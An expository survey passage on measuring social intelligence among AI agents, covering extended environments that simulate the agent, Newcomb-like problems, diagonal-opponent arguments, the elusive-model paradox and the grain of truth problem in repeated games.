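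Cooperation did not help much. When every agent received the group's average reward, the learning programs did just as badly in the group of six, where their tables were as large as before. In a group with only the random agent, they did worse than in competition. The researchers thought this was partly because an agent could not easily tell whether its own action or another agent's had earned the reward. When only the three learning programs were present, they did slightly better than in competition, especially SARSA. When two Q-learning agents competed as a team against two SARSA agents, neither team did significantly better, but in each team one member typically collected about 0.13 and the other almost nothing.

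The researchers found it encouraging for the Darwin–Wallace distribution that even dull agents made the test much harder. They concluded that a single generation might be enough for a big change, and that testers might be able to measure social intelligence with opponents of lower ability. But a random agent has no plans to anticipate. The programs failed because their tables treated every arrangement of agents as a separate situation, and a program that generalised across similar arrangements might have coped. The experiments therefore show that adding agents can make a test harder without making it a test of skill against peers. The researchers guessed that people would manage in the environments where Q-learning failed, in which case the test would at least distinguish people from Q-learning, but they did not test people.

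### A definition with separate weights for the other agents

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, define social intelligence as expected performance in a set of environments with other agents. An environment has one or more numbered places, called slots, and a line-up is a list of the agents that fill them. The score of agent π is

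Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) · Σ_i w_S(i, μ) · Σ_l w_L(l) · R_i(μ, l, π)

The first sum runs over environments, the second over the slots π could occupy, and the third over line-ups of agents for the remaining slots. R_i is π's expected average reward in slot i, and the three w terms are weights. Agents on the same team always receive the same reward, so the definition covers cooperation as well as competition. If every environment has only one slot and w_M is 2^(−K), the definition becomes essentially the universal intelligence measure, with average rewards instead of total rewards.

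The main advantage is that an opponent's weight no longer depends on the length of its program. But someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent playing matching pennies earns 1 against an opponent that alternates heads and tails, and −1 against an opponent that predicts the agent's moves. The agent scores 0.8 if the alternating opponent has a weight of 0.9 and the predicting one 0.1, and −0.8 if the weights are swapped. A random player scores 0 in both cases.

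Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore list properties that a good test should have. The main ones are as follows.

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Action dependency | Whether an agent acts differently when the other agents change |
| Reward dependency | Whether its reward changes when the other agents change |
| Slot reward dependency | Whether agents tend to gain together or at each other's expense |
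| Anticipation | Whether an agent earns more with a non-random agent than with a random one |
| Discrimination | Whether different agents get different scores |
| Grading | Whether results between pairs give a consistent order |
| Validity | Whether the test covers the whole of the intended ability and nothing else |
| Reliability | How close a test result is to the true score |
| Efficiency | How much reliability the test gives for the time it takes |

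The first two properties are needed because agents can share an environment without interacting. For example, two agents could each solve a separate maze and then both receive the average of their scores as a reward. Their rewards would be perfectly correlated, even though neither agent could notice or influence the other.

Matching pennies does well on some of these properties. It is purely competitive, and because every move has an immediate result, a few dozen rounds are often enough for a good estimate. But its usefulness depends heavily on the choice of opponents. Against random players, every agent has the same expected score, so the test can't tell agents apart. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the game is not a valid test of social intelligence on its own, because it involves no cooperation, a random player does equally well against everyone, and a program built only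 for this game might beat people.

The anticipation property comes closest to the question of peers, but a test can get the top value for it without including any opponent that anticipates anything. In a competitive game, anticipation is half the difference between an agent's reward against a given opponent and its reward against a random one. For a group of opponents, the formula uses the one that gives the agent the largest benefit. In matching pennies the maximum is 1/2, and an agent can reach it by beating a player that always chooses α. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call their formula a simplified approximation and say that the concept is very hard to formalise.

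A more practical reason to include peers is efficiency. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, point out that a test wastes time if the opponents or teammates are so good or so bad that the agent's actions hardly matter. Opponents of roughly equal ability avoid this, but the tester has to know the agent's level to choose them.

### Free parameters and the problem of circularity

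The Darwin–Wallace distribution uses other agents to measure intelligence without strict circularity, because it does not require knowing beforehand how intelligent those agents are. It starts with random programs, and each later stage uses only rewards from earlier ones. In practice, the random programs are too simple for this process to produce capable agents, so testers have to supply capable agents themselves. Their judgement about which agents to include then partly replaces the formula.

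The distribution is also uncomputable, but this is no reason to prefer the older universal intelligence measure, which has the same problem. Versions that take running time into account are computable, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues still consider them intractable.

The free parameters are a more serious weakness. The universal intelligence measure depends mainly on one reference machine, while the Darwin–Wallace distribution needs one for environments and another for agents. It also depends on the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rule and the rate at which environments change. If the environment never changes, specialists can take over. If there are few steps, nearly all the agents are trivial. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal amounts to infinitely many definitions but give no rule for choosing between them.

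Even with all the parameters fixed, the opponents are not necessarily peers of the agent under test. Every agent tested at degree i faces the same distribution, which may be far too hard for a simple learning program and far too easy for an expert. A tester could look for the degree at which an agent does about as well as its opponents and report that as its level. This would compare the agent with others of similar ability, but the result would be a position in the series of degrees rather than an average over all environments.

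## Environments that can simulate the agent being tested

The Darwin–Wallace distribution requires capable opponents, which testers have to supply in practice. The agent under test already has exactly the right ability, so a short program can include an able opponent by running a copy of that agent, as Alexander proposed in 2022. Programs have long learned games such as backgammon and StarCraft II by playing against themselves. Alexander would use self-play to measure general ability rather than to train an agent for one game.

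### One test in place of many

Alexander starts with any collection of agents and tests, such as game-playing programs and Atari games, and a rule for scoring them, then adds tests that can query, at any point, what the agent under test would do in any situation. The agents stay the same, so a program built for ordinary tests can take the new ones.

The main result is the deparametrization theorem. Let F be a program that takes an agent a and produces an ordinary test F(a), such as a game of chess against a. Then there is a single extended test F*, about as complex as F, on which every agent a gets the same score as on F(a).

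The proof defines F* as the program that runs F on whichever agent is under test, then runs the resulting test. When agent a takes F*, the test behaves exactly like F(a). The theorem assumes that scores depend only on what programs do, not on how their code is written, so a gets the same score on both. F* is hardly longer than F because it adds only a fixed instruction.

Suppose the rules of chess take 1,000 bits, the agent takes 10,000, and an instruction to call the agent takes 20. An ordinary environment in which the agent plays itself has a weight of about 2^(−11,000), while the extended version has a weight of about 2^(−1,020). The second weight is about 10^3,004 times the first but still less than 10^(−307), because the extended environment must still describe the game even though it no longer has to describe the opponent. The theorem therefore helps most with a fixed set of simple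 tests that all count equally.

The theorem also covers only games between an agent and itself. A test against any other able agent is as long as before, so Alexander calls the theorem a partial solution. But Alexander sees an advantage in using copies, because an opponent built from a huge neural network would favour agents of the same kind. Using such an opponent would be arbitrary, like judging a Martian by how well it can raise a human baby. It would be fairer to ask how well Martians and humans can each raise a baby of their own kind.

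### Rock-paper-scissors against a better-trained copy

Alexander argues that playing against a copy of oneself can still be social, because an agent's behaviour depends on its whole history, so a copy with a different history can behave quite differently. For example, the agent could play chess against a copy with 50 years of random experience. That copy would not share the agent's memories, and the agent might not even recognise it.

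Alexander's worked example is rock-paper-scissors against a copy of the agent that trains twice as much. The environment creates an untrained copy, and both players begin as if the other had just played paper. In each round, each player chooses a move after seeing the other's previous one. The agent learns from the round once, while the copy receives the opposite reward and learns from it twice. The environment's code takes 10 or 20 lines, however complex the agent is.

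Suppose the agent estimates how much each move earns and shifts that estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If a move with an estimate of 0 loses and earns −1, the agent lowers the estimate to −0.1. The copy makes the same adjustment twice and ends at −0.19. It reacts to results almost twice as fast, so the two players' habits soon diverge.

They don't always diverge, though. If all the estimates start at 0 and the agent always picks the move with the highest estimate, breaking ties in a fixed way, both players make the same first move and draw. The reward of 0 leaves their estimates unchanged, so they repeat this forever. Alexander allows for such degenerate cases.

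A player that chooses at random averages 0, because its copy also plays at random. Alexander argues that this does not make the test trivial, since a good learner should keep exploring, and an agent that settles for random play would miss the chance to exploit flawed opponents. That is a good reason to include other tests, but in this one the copy's extra training might let it anticipate a learner's moves. The learner would then score below 0 and rank behind the random player.

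### A measure of self-reflection

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the universal intelligence measure. An extended environment receives the agent as well as the history so far, so it can calculate what the agent would do after any other history. An ordinary environment counts as an extended one that uses only the history. The new score, Υ_ext, has the same formula as the original, but the sum runs over all computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. For simplicity, the formal definition leaves out randomness.

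The extended environment runs a separate copy of the agent, so the agent's own memory does not change. An ordinary environment could not achieve the same effect by rewinding and sending the agent down a second path, because the agent would remember the first. Alexander and colleagues argue that an extended environment will often seem random to an agent that ignores its own hypothetical behaviour. They therefore interpret Υ_ext as a measure of self-reflection.

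The new measure can distinguish agents that the original cannot. The proof uses two agents and two actions, a and b. The first agent always takes a, and the second does too, except after one particular history, in which it has just taken b and received no reward. Since the second agent never takes b at the start, this history never occurs, and the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. But an extended environment can simulate each agent after that history and give a reward of 1 if it takes a and 0 if it takes b, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. To show that total scores can differ too, Alexander and colleagues choose a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to this environment.

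### The Tempting Button

The Tempting Button environment is a less artificial example. On a random quarter of turns, the agent sees a button, and it earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button and the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead simulates a copy of the agent to determine what it would do if there were a button. The agent earns −1 if the copy would push it and 1 if not.

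Always pushing earns an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing earns −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. An agent that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs (Q-learning, DQN, A2C and PPO) for 100,000 turns each, repeating the test with five random seeds. DQN replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly.

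| Program | Average reward per turn | Equivalent rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that pushes half the time, which averages a reward of 0. Whenever there is a button, pushing it earns 2 more than leaving it alone, and these programs learn by crediting individual actions with the rewards that follow.

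An agent could discover the pattern by trial and error with whole policies, although Alexander and colleagues suggest that it would have to ask itself what it would do if it saw a button. It could leave the button alone for 1,000 turns, then push it whenever it appeared for the next 1,000. Its average reward would be about 0.5 under the first policy and about −0.5 under the second, so it could choose the better one without examining itself.

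### Newcomb's problem

Tempting Button resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both earns $1,000 more than taking it alone, but players who take only the opaque box tend to leave with far more money.

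Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study environments whose responses depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains 5 and an opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and both boxes otherwise, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

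Bell and colleagues prove that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that takes only the best actions given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5, so the learners can't learn to benefit from being predicted to take one box, which would earn 10. They do better in pure competition. Against an opponent who knows their policy at rock-paper-scissors, some of them learn to be unpredictable by choosing uniformly at random, which is the best they can do.

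This matters for real encounters between agents. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that rarely take risks. Careful driving may do well in a trial where other drivers don't know what to expect, but drivers who learn that these cars always give way may cut them off more often. Drivers can learn enough about the car's policy from experience or news reports, without simulating it.

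Extended environments are more general than those of Bell and colleagues, which can depend only on what the agent would do in situations that differ from the real one in the latest observation. Tempting Button meets this restriction. The failure is not inevitable for every learning program. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that judges a policy by its worst result among a set of hypotheses. It chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, although their implementation handles only simple problems whose state does not change.

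### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also describe a modification, called the reality check, that can raise an agent's score in some extended environments without changing its actual behavior. The modified agent looks at its history and checks whether it would have taken the actions recorded there. If so, it acts as it did before the modification; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. A real history always passes the check, so in ordinary environments the agent behaves exactly as before.

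The reality check can help in an environment that rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. On each turn, the environment shows a copy of the agent the history so far, with every reward changed to 0. The agent earns 1 if it acts as the copy does and −1 otherwise. A Q-learner's actions depend on past rewards, so the altered history will almost certainly come to include an action that the Q-learner would not have taken if those rewards had been 0. A copy with the reality check then repeats its first action on every later turn, so the environment rewards the agent for doing the same, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

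An earlier version of the paper by Alexander and colleagues reports average scores over 25 extended environments and their opposites, which reverse the sign of every reward. An agent that ignores its environment therefore scores 0.

| Agent | Original score | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
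| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

All four standard programs improved, PPO by far the most. But "Simple", which just takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the same observation, scored highest. The researchers attributed its high score to their unsophisticated set of environments. They later combined two of the environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent also had to choose between versions of each action that had the same effect on the cart, and it was penalized for choosing the wrong one. The reality check improved both DQN and PPO in these harder tests.

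The modified agents probably don't understand themselves any better. Checking one's past actions is a kind of self-reflection, as Alexander and colleagues say, but the agents gain because the check makes the copy's behaviour trivial. The same effect could invalidate the rock-paper-scissors test. The copy learns from each round twice, and the first update may change its preferred move. The second update then describes a move the copy would no longer make, so the reality check makes it play the same move from then on. The agent can now beat the copy, although it has become no better against anyone else.

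Alexander and colleagues recognise that an environment could instead punish agents whose copies freeze, and that the overall effect on Υ_ext depends on the reference machine. They consider such environments contrived and think a natural machine would probably favour the reality check. This would be a defect in a test of skill against peers.

### Behaviour that never occurs

What an agent would do can matter even if it never does it, as when a threat of retaliation prevents an attack. The original measure already reflects how an agent responds to attack, because the attack does happen in other environments. It omits only what the agent would do after taking an action that it never actually takes. A peer would seldom have a reason to care about that, and could hardly find out without running the agent's program.

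One possible fix is to let environments simulate the agent only on histories in which it takes actions it would really have taken. The two agents in the proof would then score the same, and the reality check would have no effect. Tempting Button would still work, because it changes only what the agent has just seen.

Evidence is mixed on whether current AI systems have the self-knowledge that Υ_ext is meant to reward. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.24, compared with 0.28 when they were asked about capable AI agents in general. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted themselves somewhat better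 than other models could. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's next answer or its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, so models may know more about their next response than about their general tendencies.

General knowledge of how agents behave may matter as much as self-knowledge for dealing with peers. An extended environment rewards both if its simulated copy of the agent behaves like other agents, but only self-knowledge if the copy does not.

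### Whether a copy is a peer

A copy of the agent has the same ability and can respond to it, so it meets the basic definition of a peer, but it also shares the agent's habits and blind spots. Bell and colleagues consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. Always playing rock draws every round and earns 0, while random play averages −3. Against an opponent who learns, always playing rock soon earns −10 per round and random play still averages −3, so the test against a copy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

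Cooperation with a copy can be just as misleading. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares results in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one kitchen, programs trained by ordinary self-play averaged 154 with a partner from the same training run but −55 with a partner from a separate run of the same method. Each pair had developed conventions that did not work with other partners.

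The gap was much smaller for policies that language models wrote as code after being told to make them work with independently developed partners. GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 138 with their own partners and 137 with those from separate runs. In another kitchen, where the cooks had to form conventions during play, Claude Opus 5's policies averaged 209 with their own partners and 120 with those from separate runs. A score with a copy can therefore be close to the score with independent partners or far above it, and the score with the copy alone is not enough to tell which.

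An agent may also treat a copy of itself differently once it recognises the copy. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), pairs of different language models decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Under more than half of the combinations of instructions, the models contributed different amounts when told they were playing against themselves than when told they were playing against another AI agent.

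## Why an agent's equals can escape its predictions

An environment that runs a copy of the agent can work out the agent's next move and choose the reply that beats it. An agent that always does the same thing after the same history can never learn to predict such an opponent. The problem is whether the opponents an agent can learn to predict include its equals, so giving the game more weight would not help.

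### An opponent built from the agent

Suppose the agent plays matching pennies and wins when the choices match. It is deterministic and computable, so some program π gives its next choice after any history. The opponent runs π on the history so far to find out whether the agent will choose α or β, then chooses the other.

The agent loses every round, whatever it learns from its defeats, because its new behaviour still comes from the same program, and the opponent runs that program on the same history. This is within the rules because the opponent calculates the agent's choice without seeing it.

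This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs something to differ from a given rule at every step. The opponent's program needs only the agent's program, the rules of the game and a fixed instruction to choose the opposite. Its complexity is therefore at most K(π) + c, where c is the same for every agent. If the agent takes 10,000 bits and c is 200, the opponent takes at most 10,200 bits.

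This opponent runs the same program π whichever agent it faces, so it is an ordinary computable environment rather than an extended one. Another agent could win every round by doing the opposite of what π would do. If the rewards shrink so that they add up to 1, that agent earns 1 and π earns 0. Every deterministic computable agent therefore misses reward worth at least 2^(−K(π)−c) in the universal intelligence measure. This minimum loss shrinks as the agent's program gets longer, and for the 10,000-bit agent it could be less than 10^(−3,070).

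The diagonal opponent may have no other ability. If π always chooses α, the opponent always chooses β, which makes it easy to beat. The opponent also doesn't have to react to the agent. Both programs are deterministic, so the match can go only one way, and a program could calculate the opponent's moves in advance and play them back. The diagonal argument is therefore about the limits of prediction in general, and it applies to peers because they are among the things an agent has to predict.

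Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved the result for programs that guess the next digit of a binary sequence. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any computable predictor, Legg constructs a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. This sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more, because otherwise those sequences would include the one it always gets wrong.

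A program needs to be only slightly longer than n bits to learn to predict every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate. Legg's example runs all of those programs side by side and predicts with one that has matched the sequence so far.

A complex sequence can become easy to predict. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. An agent may also learn to predict an opponent far more complex than itself if the opponent has simple habits. But it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict every opponent about as complex as itself.

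### What randomising protects and what it costs

An opponent that has the agent's program can't predict the result of a coin the agent tosses during the game, but it can calculate the probability of each choice. If the agent will choose α with probability 0.9, the opponent chooses β and the agent wins 10% of the time. Legg uses the same method to show that random guessing does not avoid the problem, because for any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts correctly no more than about half the time.

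An agent that tosses a fair coin every round is guaranteed to win half the rounds on average, but it can't exploit weaker opponents. To exploit them, it must accept a lower guarantee. Suppose it acts on its best prediction in a proportion q of rounds, chosen at random, and tosses a coin in the rest. It wins a proportion (1 + q)/2 of the rounds against an opponent whose pattern it has found, and (1 − q)/2 against an opponent that knows its program and its current prediction. If q is 0.6, it wins 80% of rounds against the first opponent and 20% against the second.

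Over a long match, the agent can do better by tracking its results. It could look for patterns until it has lost 100 more rounds than it has won, then toss coins. Against its diagonal opponent it loses 100 rounds and then breaks even, so its long-run average is still one half, and against a simple opponent it may never have to toss a coin. But early losses greatly reduce its score under a measure that gives most weight to early rewards. An opponent could also start with a difficult pattern and become easy to exploit after the agent has stopped looking.

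Randomising also guarantees only a minimum. In a game where both players can gain by cooperating, that minimum may be far less than they could earn together.

### A contest of computing power

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Hibbard studied this contest as a game of matching pennies between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 based on the other's earlier choices. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match.

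Hibbard proved that the outcome depends on computing power. For any computable limit on running time, some predictor eventually predicts every evader that stays within the limit. In round n, this predictor runs every evader program of up to n bits for the permitted time. It discards the programs that disagree with the evader's past choices and uses the output of the first remaining program as its prediction. Once the real evader's program is on the list, each wrong program ahead of it can cause at most one more mistake before it is discarded, so the mistakes eventually stop. Reversing the predictor's output gives an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the limit.

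The winning program needs far more computing time than its opponents. In round 100 it has to run more than 10^30 programs, and by round 400 more than 10^120, the physicist Seth Lloyd's upper estimate of the number of elementary operations the universe has ever performed. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough advantage in computing time is decisive, but no real player could win by this method.

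A truly random player still breaks even against a much more powerful opponent, but a pseudo-random one may not, because its choices come from a program that the opponent can find.

Hibbard also ran experiments with small programs that recorded their opponents' habits in lookup tables. A player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the table space and kept it, though more frequent random choices made the contest stable. Hibbard saw the takeovers as evidence of an unstable arms race at realistic levels of computing power. But the rule of giving winners more space encouraged them, so the experiments mainly show that a larger table was enough to sustain a lead.

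Hibbard later based an intelligence measure on the game. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops versions that rank a predictor by the growth rate of the running times allowed to the evaders it can predict. Such measures test a predictor against opponents, but it gets credit mostly for beating programs with much less computing time than its own.

### The elusive-model paradox

Hibbard's theorem leaves open what happens when neither player has an advantage. For example, a predator has to go where its prey goes, and the prey has to go somewhere else. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe "mind-reading" (forming a mental representation of another individual) as essential for both. If each animal can work out what the other will do, the predator goes where the prey will be and the prey goes where the predator will not be, but they can't both succeed.

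*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the history of this puzzle. The philosopher Michael Scriven used an early form of it in 1965 to argue that human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, and David Lewis and Jane Richardson published a refutation the next year. Dowe later rediscovered the puzzle and named it the elusive-model paradox.

If the predator runs the prey's program, which runs the predator's program, which runs the prey's again, neither calculation finishes and neither animal reaches a decision. The animals also can't always check in advance whether a calculation will finish, because no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, in every case.

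Brand and Dowe asked which side has the advantage in endlessly repeated matching pennies. They first considered programs that always finish. A player may pick its program at random before the match but can't toss coins during it. They proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever probabilities the evader uses to pick its program, some finite list of programs covers, say, 99% of the cases. A pursuer with this list uses the first program to predict the evader's moves until a prediction fails, then switches to the next. If the evader's program is on the list, the pursuer wins every round after a finite number of mistakes. An evader can do the same to any pursuer by playing the opposite of each prediction. Each player can therefore win almost everything if it knows how the other will choose a program, so no pair of strategies is stable.

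The result changes if programs may run forever and, under Brand and Dowe's convention, a program that never answers counts as choosing 0. The pursuer then has a strategy that beats every evader in all but a finite number of rounds. It runs a copy of each program from a list of all programs, moving to the next after each mistake. If the evader's program never answers, the pursuer's copy never answers either, so the choices still match. The evader can't use the same strategy, because it would have to answer 1 exactly when the pursuer's program never answers, and no program can do that in general. The pursuer's advantage is only theoretical, since a real player that never answers would fail to move.

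### AIXI against AIXI

AIXI is ideal because it can eventually predict any computable sequence. Legg showed that no computable predictor can do this, so AIXI must be uncomputable.

Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies. No program can reproduce AIXI, so the environments that each agent considers possible generally don't include a game against another AIXI agent. Each agent then assigns the true environment a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The theorem that AIXI's predictions approach the truth requires the true environment to start with a positive probability, so it does not apply here.

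In each round one agent wins and the other loses. If both were sure of the other's next choice, both were right, and both acted on it to win, both would win the round, which is impossible. So in every round at least one of them is wrong, is unsure, or is not trying to win that round. This does not imply that either agent would play badly, and if one wins less than half the time, the other wins more than half.

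AIXI might also predict the other agent fairly well for a time. For any finite number of rounds, a table of the other agent's replies is a computable environment that matches that agent exactly. But a table of irregular moves needs about one bit per move, so its initial probability is so low that the table runs out by the time the evidence has made up for it. AIXI can therefore gain an advantage only if the other agent's choices contain some regularity. Without a guarantee, the two might settle into irregular play in which each wins about half the time, or one might start with a more useful reference machine and stay ahead.

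Adding AIXI to the set of possible environments would not solve the problem. An agent that considered this larger set would be more powerful than AIXI, and its own equals would generally be missing from the set. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that learns by Bayes' rule usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two equal agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

### The grain of truth problem

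A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the way the other players really behave. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from this set. The best responses must be in the set because the opponents choose best responses too.

Very small sets can easily meet this condition. For example, if each player's only permitted strategy is its part of a Nash equilibrium, the sets already contain the best responses, but the players have nothing to learn. The set of all possible strategies fails the condition because it is uncountably infinite, so no player can give every strategy in it a positive probability.

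The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why a grain of truth matters. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, sets out the premises of their theorem:

- The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs and sees what everyone does.
- Each has beliefs about the others' strategies and treats those strategies as independent of one another.
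- Each chooses a strategy that maximises its expected discounted payoff, given those beliefs.
- Any course of events that has a positive probability in reality also has a positive probability under each player's beliefs. A grain of truth ensures this.

Under these conditions, play almost certainly settles close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Each player's predictions become more accurate with experience, and a best response to a nearly correct prediction is nearly a best response to what the others actually do. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

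Kalai and Lehrer use a repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. All but one of the permitted strategies cooperate until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The remaining strategy has no set round and cooperates for as long as the other player does.

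The best responses stay within this set. Once anyone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, so it does best to defect too. Before that, a player should cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon. For example, a player who thinks the other will very probably start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9. Whatever probabilities the players give to the strategies in the set, they either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee a good result.

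Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last action, is enough to spoil this. A player who might be facing tit-for-tat may do best to cooperate again after a defection, hoping to restore cooperation, and to give up if that fails. The set contains no such strategy. Leike and colleagues say that this is typical, and that before their work researchers knew only small toy examples of sets with a grain of truth.

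### What Nachbar, Foster and Young proved

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no set of strategies can have four desirable properties at once. His results cover games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does better by replying to a known action than by committing to one first. They apply to matching pennies but not to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better within a single round of the dilemma. This is why Kalai and Lehrer's example is possible. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the four properties as follows.

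| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the others' actions |
| Caution and symmetry | The set also contains simple variations on each strategy, such as one that swaps two actions |
| Purity | For each random strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability |
| Consistency | Each player always has a nearly best response within the set |

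Matching pennies shows why these properties conflict. Suppose a player's nearly best response is a partly random strategy in the set. By purity, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the player would take with a probability of more than, say, 10%. By symmetry, the set contains a diagonal opponent, which always beats this deterministic strategy. By learnability, the player learns to predict that opponent and could then win nearly every round. But the player's strategy still makes the losing choice more than 10% of the time, so it was not a nearly best response.

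Nachbar's results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but they show that its premises are hard to satisfy in games where players want to be unpredictable. Keeping the other three properties requires giving up purity. Leike and colleagues later did this using reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that can answer questions about programs that consult them.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 without restricting the set of strategies in this way. They changed the payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range, so that a win in matching pennies might be worth 1.0037 instead of 1. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both choices have exactly the same expected value. With these payoffs the chance of that is zero, so neither player randomises. If both then learned to predict each other, the loser of each round would have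 known how to win it, and a rational player would have done so. Foster and Young proved that, for almost all such payoffs, rational players do not learn to predict each other and their play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

This argument assumes that players maximise exactly. A player willing to lose a thousandth of a point could toss a coin whenever its options were nearly equal, and two such players could stay close to equilibrium. The argument also assumes that payoffs can be any real number. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their own solution allows only a countable set of games, so it excludes most such payoffs.

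### Why real agents have the same problem

A natural reply is that every real opponent is computable, because people and machines have finite brains and memories. AIXI's hypotheses would therefore include all of them. On this view, AIXI has trouble only with other imaginary agents, so the missing peers matter only in theory.

The reply is right about AIXI, but AIXI is not a real agent either. A real agent can test only the hypotheses it has the time and memory to run. If it has a million steps to choose a move, and an equally powerful opponent uses all of its own million, running the opponent's program exactly would leave the agent no steps for choosing its move. An opponent that takes too much computation to run is therefore missing from the hypotheses a real agent can test, much as an uncomputable opponent is missing from AIXI's.

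Using a simplified model of the opponent doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose each player has 1,000 computing steps and uses half of them to simulate the other. The simulated opponent then has only 500 steps and uses 250 of them to simulate the first player. After about ten levels, one step is left, so the calculation finishes, unlike the endless one in the elusive-model paradox. But each player has modelled its equal as having half its own ability.

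Legg observes that the diagonal argument also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory, because reversing a single binary output takes almost no computation. For any deterministic predictor, there is an evader that beats it in every round using only slightly more time, and for any deterministic evader, there is a predictor that does the same. So when resources are nearly equal, neither role has a built-in advantage, and no deterministic player can be safe against every opponent.

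In practice, equals can often predict each other well, because few opponents are built to contradict one particular agent's predictions. An agent can also exploit an opponent's habit without simulating the opponent's mind. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses paper after seeing an opponent usually choose rock. They also suggest that people should treat others as having roughly the same computing power as themselves, and that any chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning must end because people's own computing power is limited.

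Partners who want to cooperate have a reason to be predictable, so the diagonal opponent threatens them much less. Each may still have to discover which of many conventions the other is using. In *Compression and intelligence*, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) argue that agents with limited resources are better off describing the world, including each other, with a single compact model than with a weighted mixture of every possible model, especially in cooperative settings. AIXI uses such a mixture, so the design that is best for an agent with unlimited computing power may not suit one that must cooperate with its equals.

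## Reflective oracles and agents that can model one another

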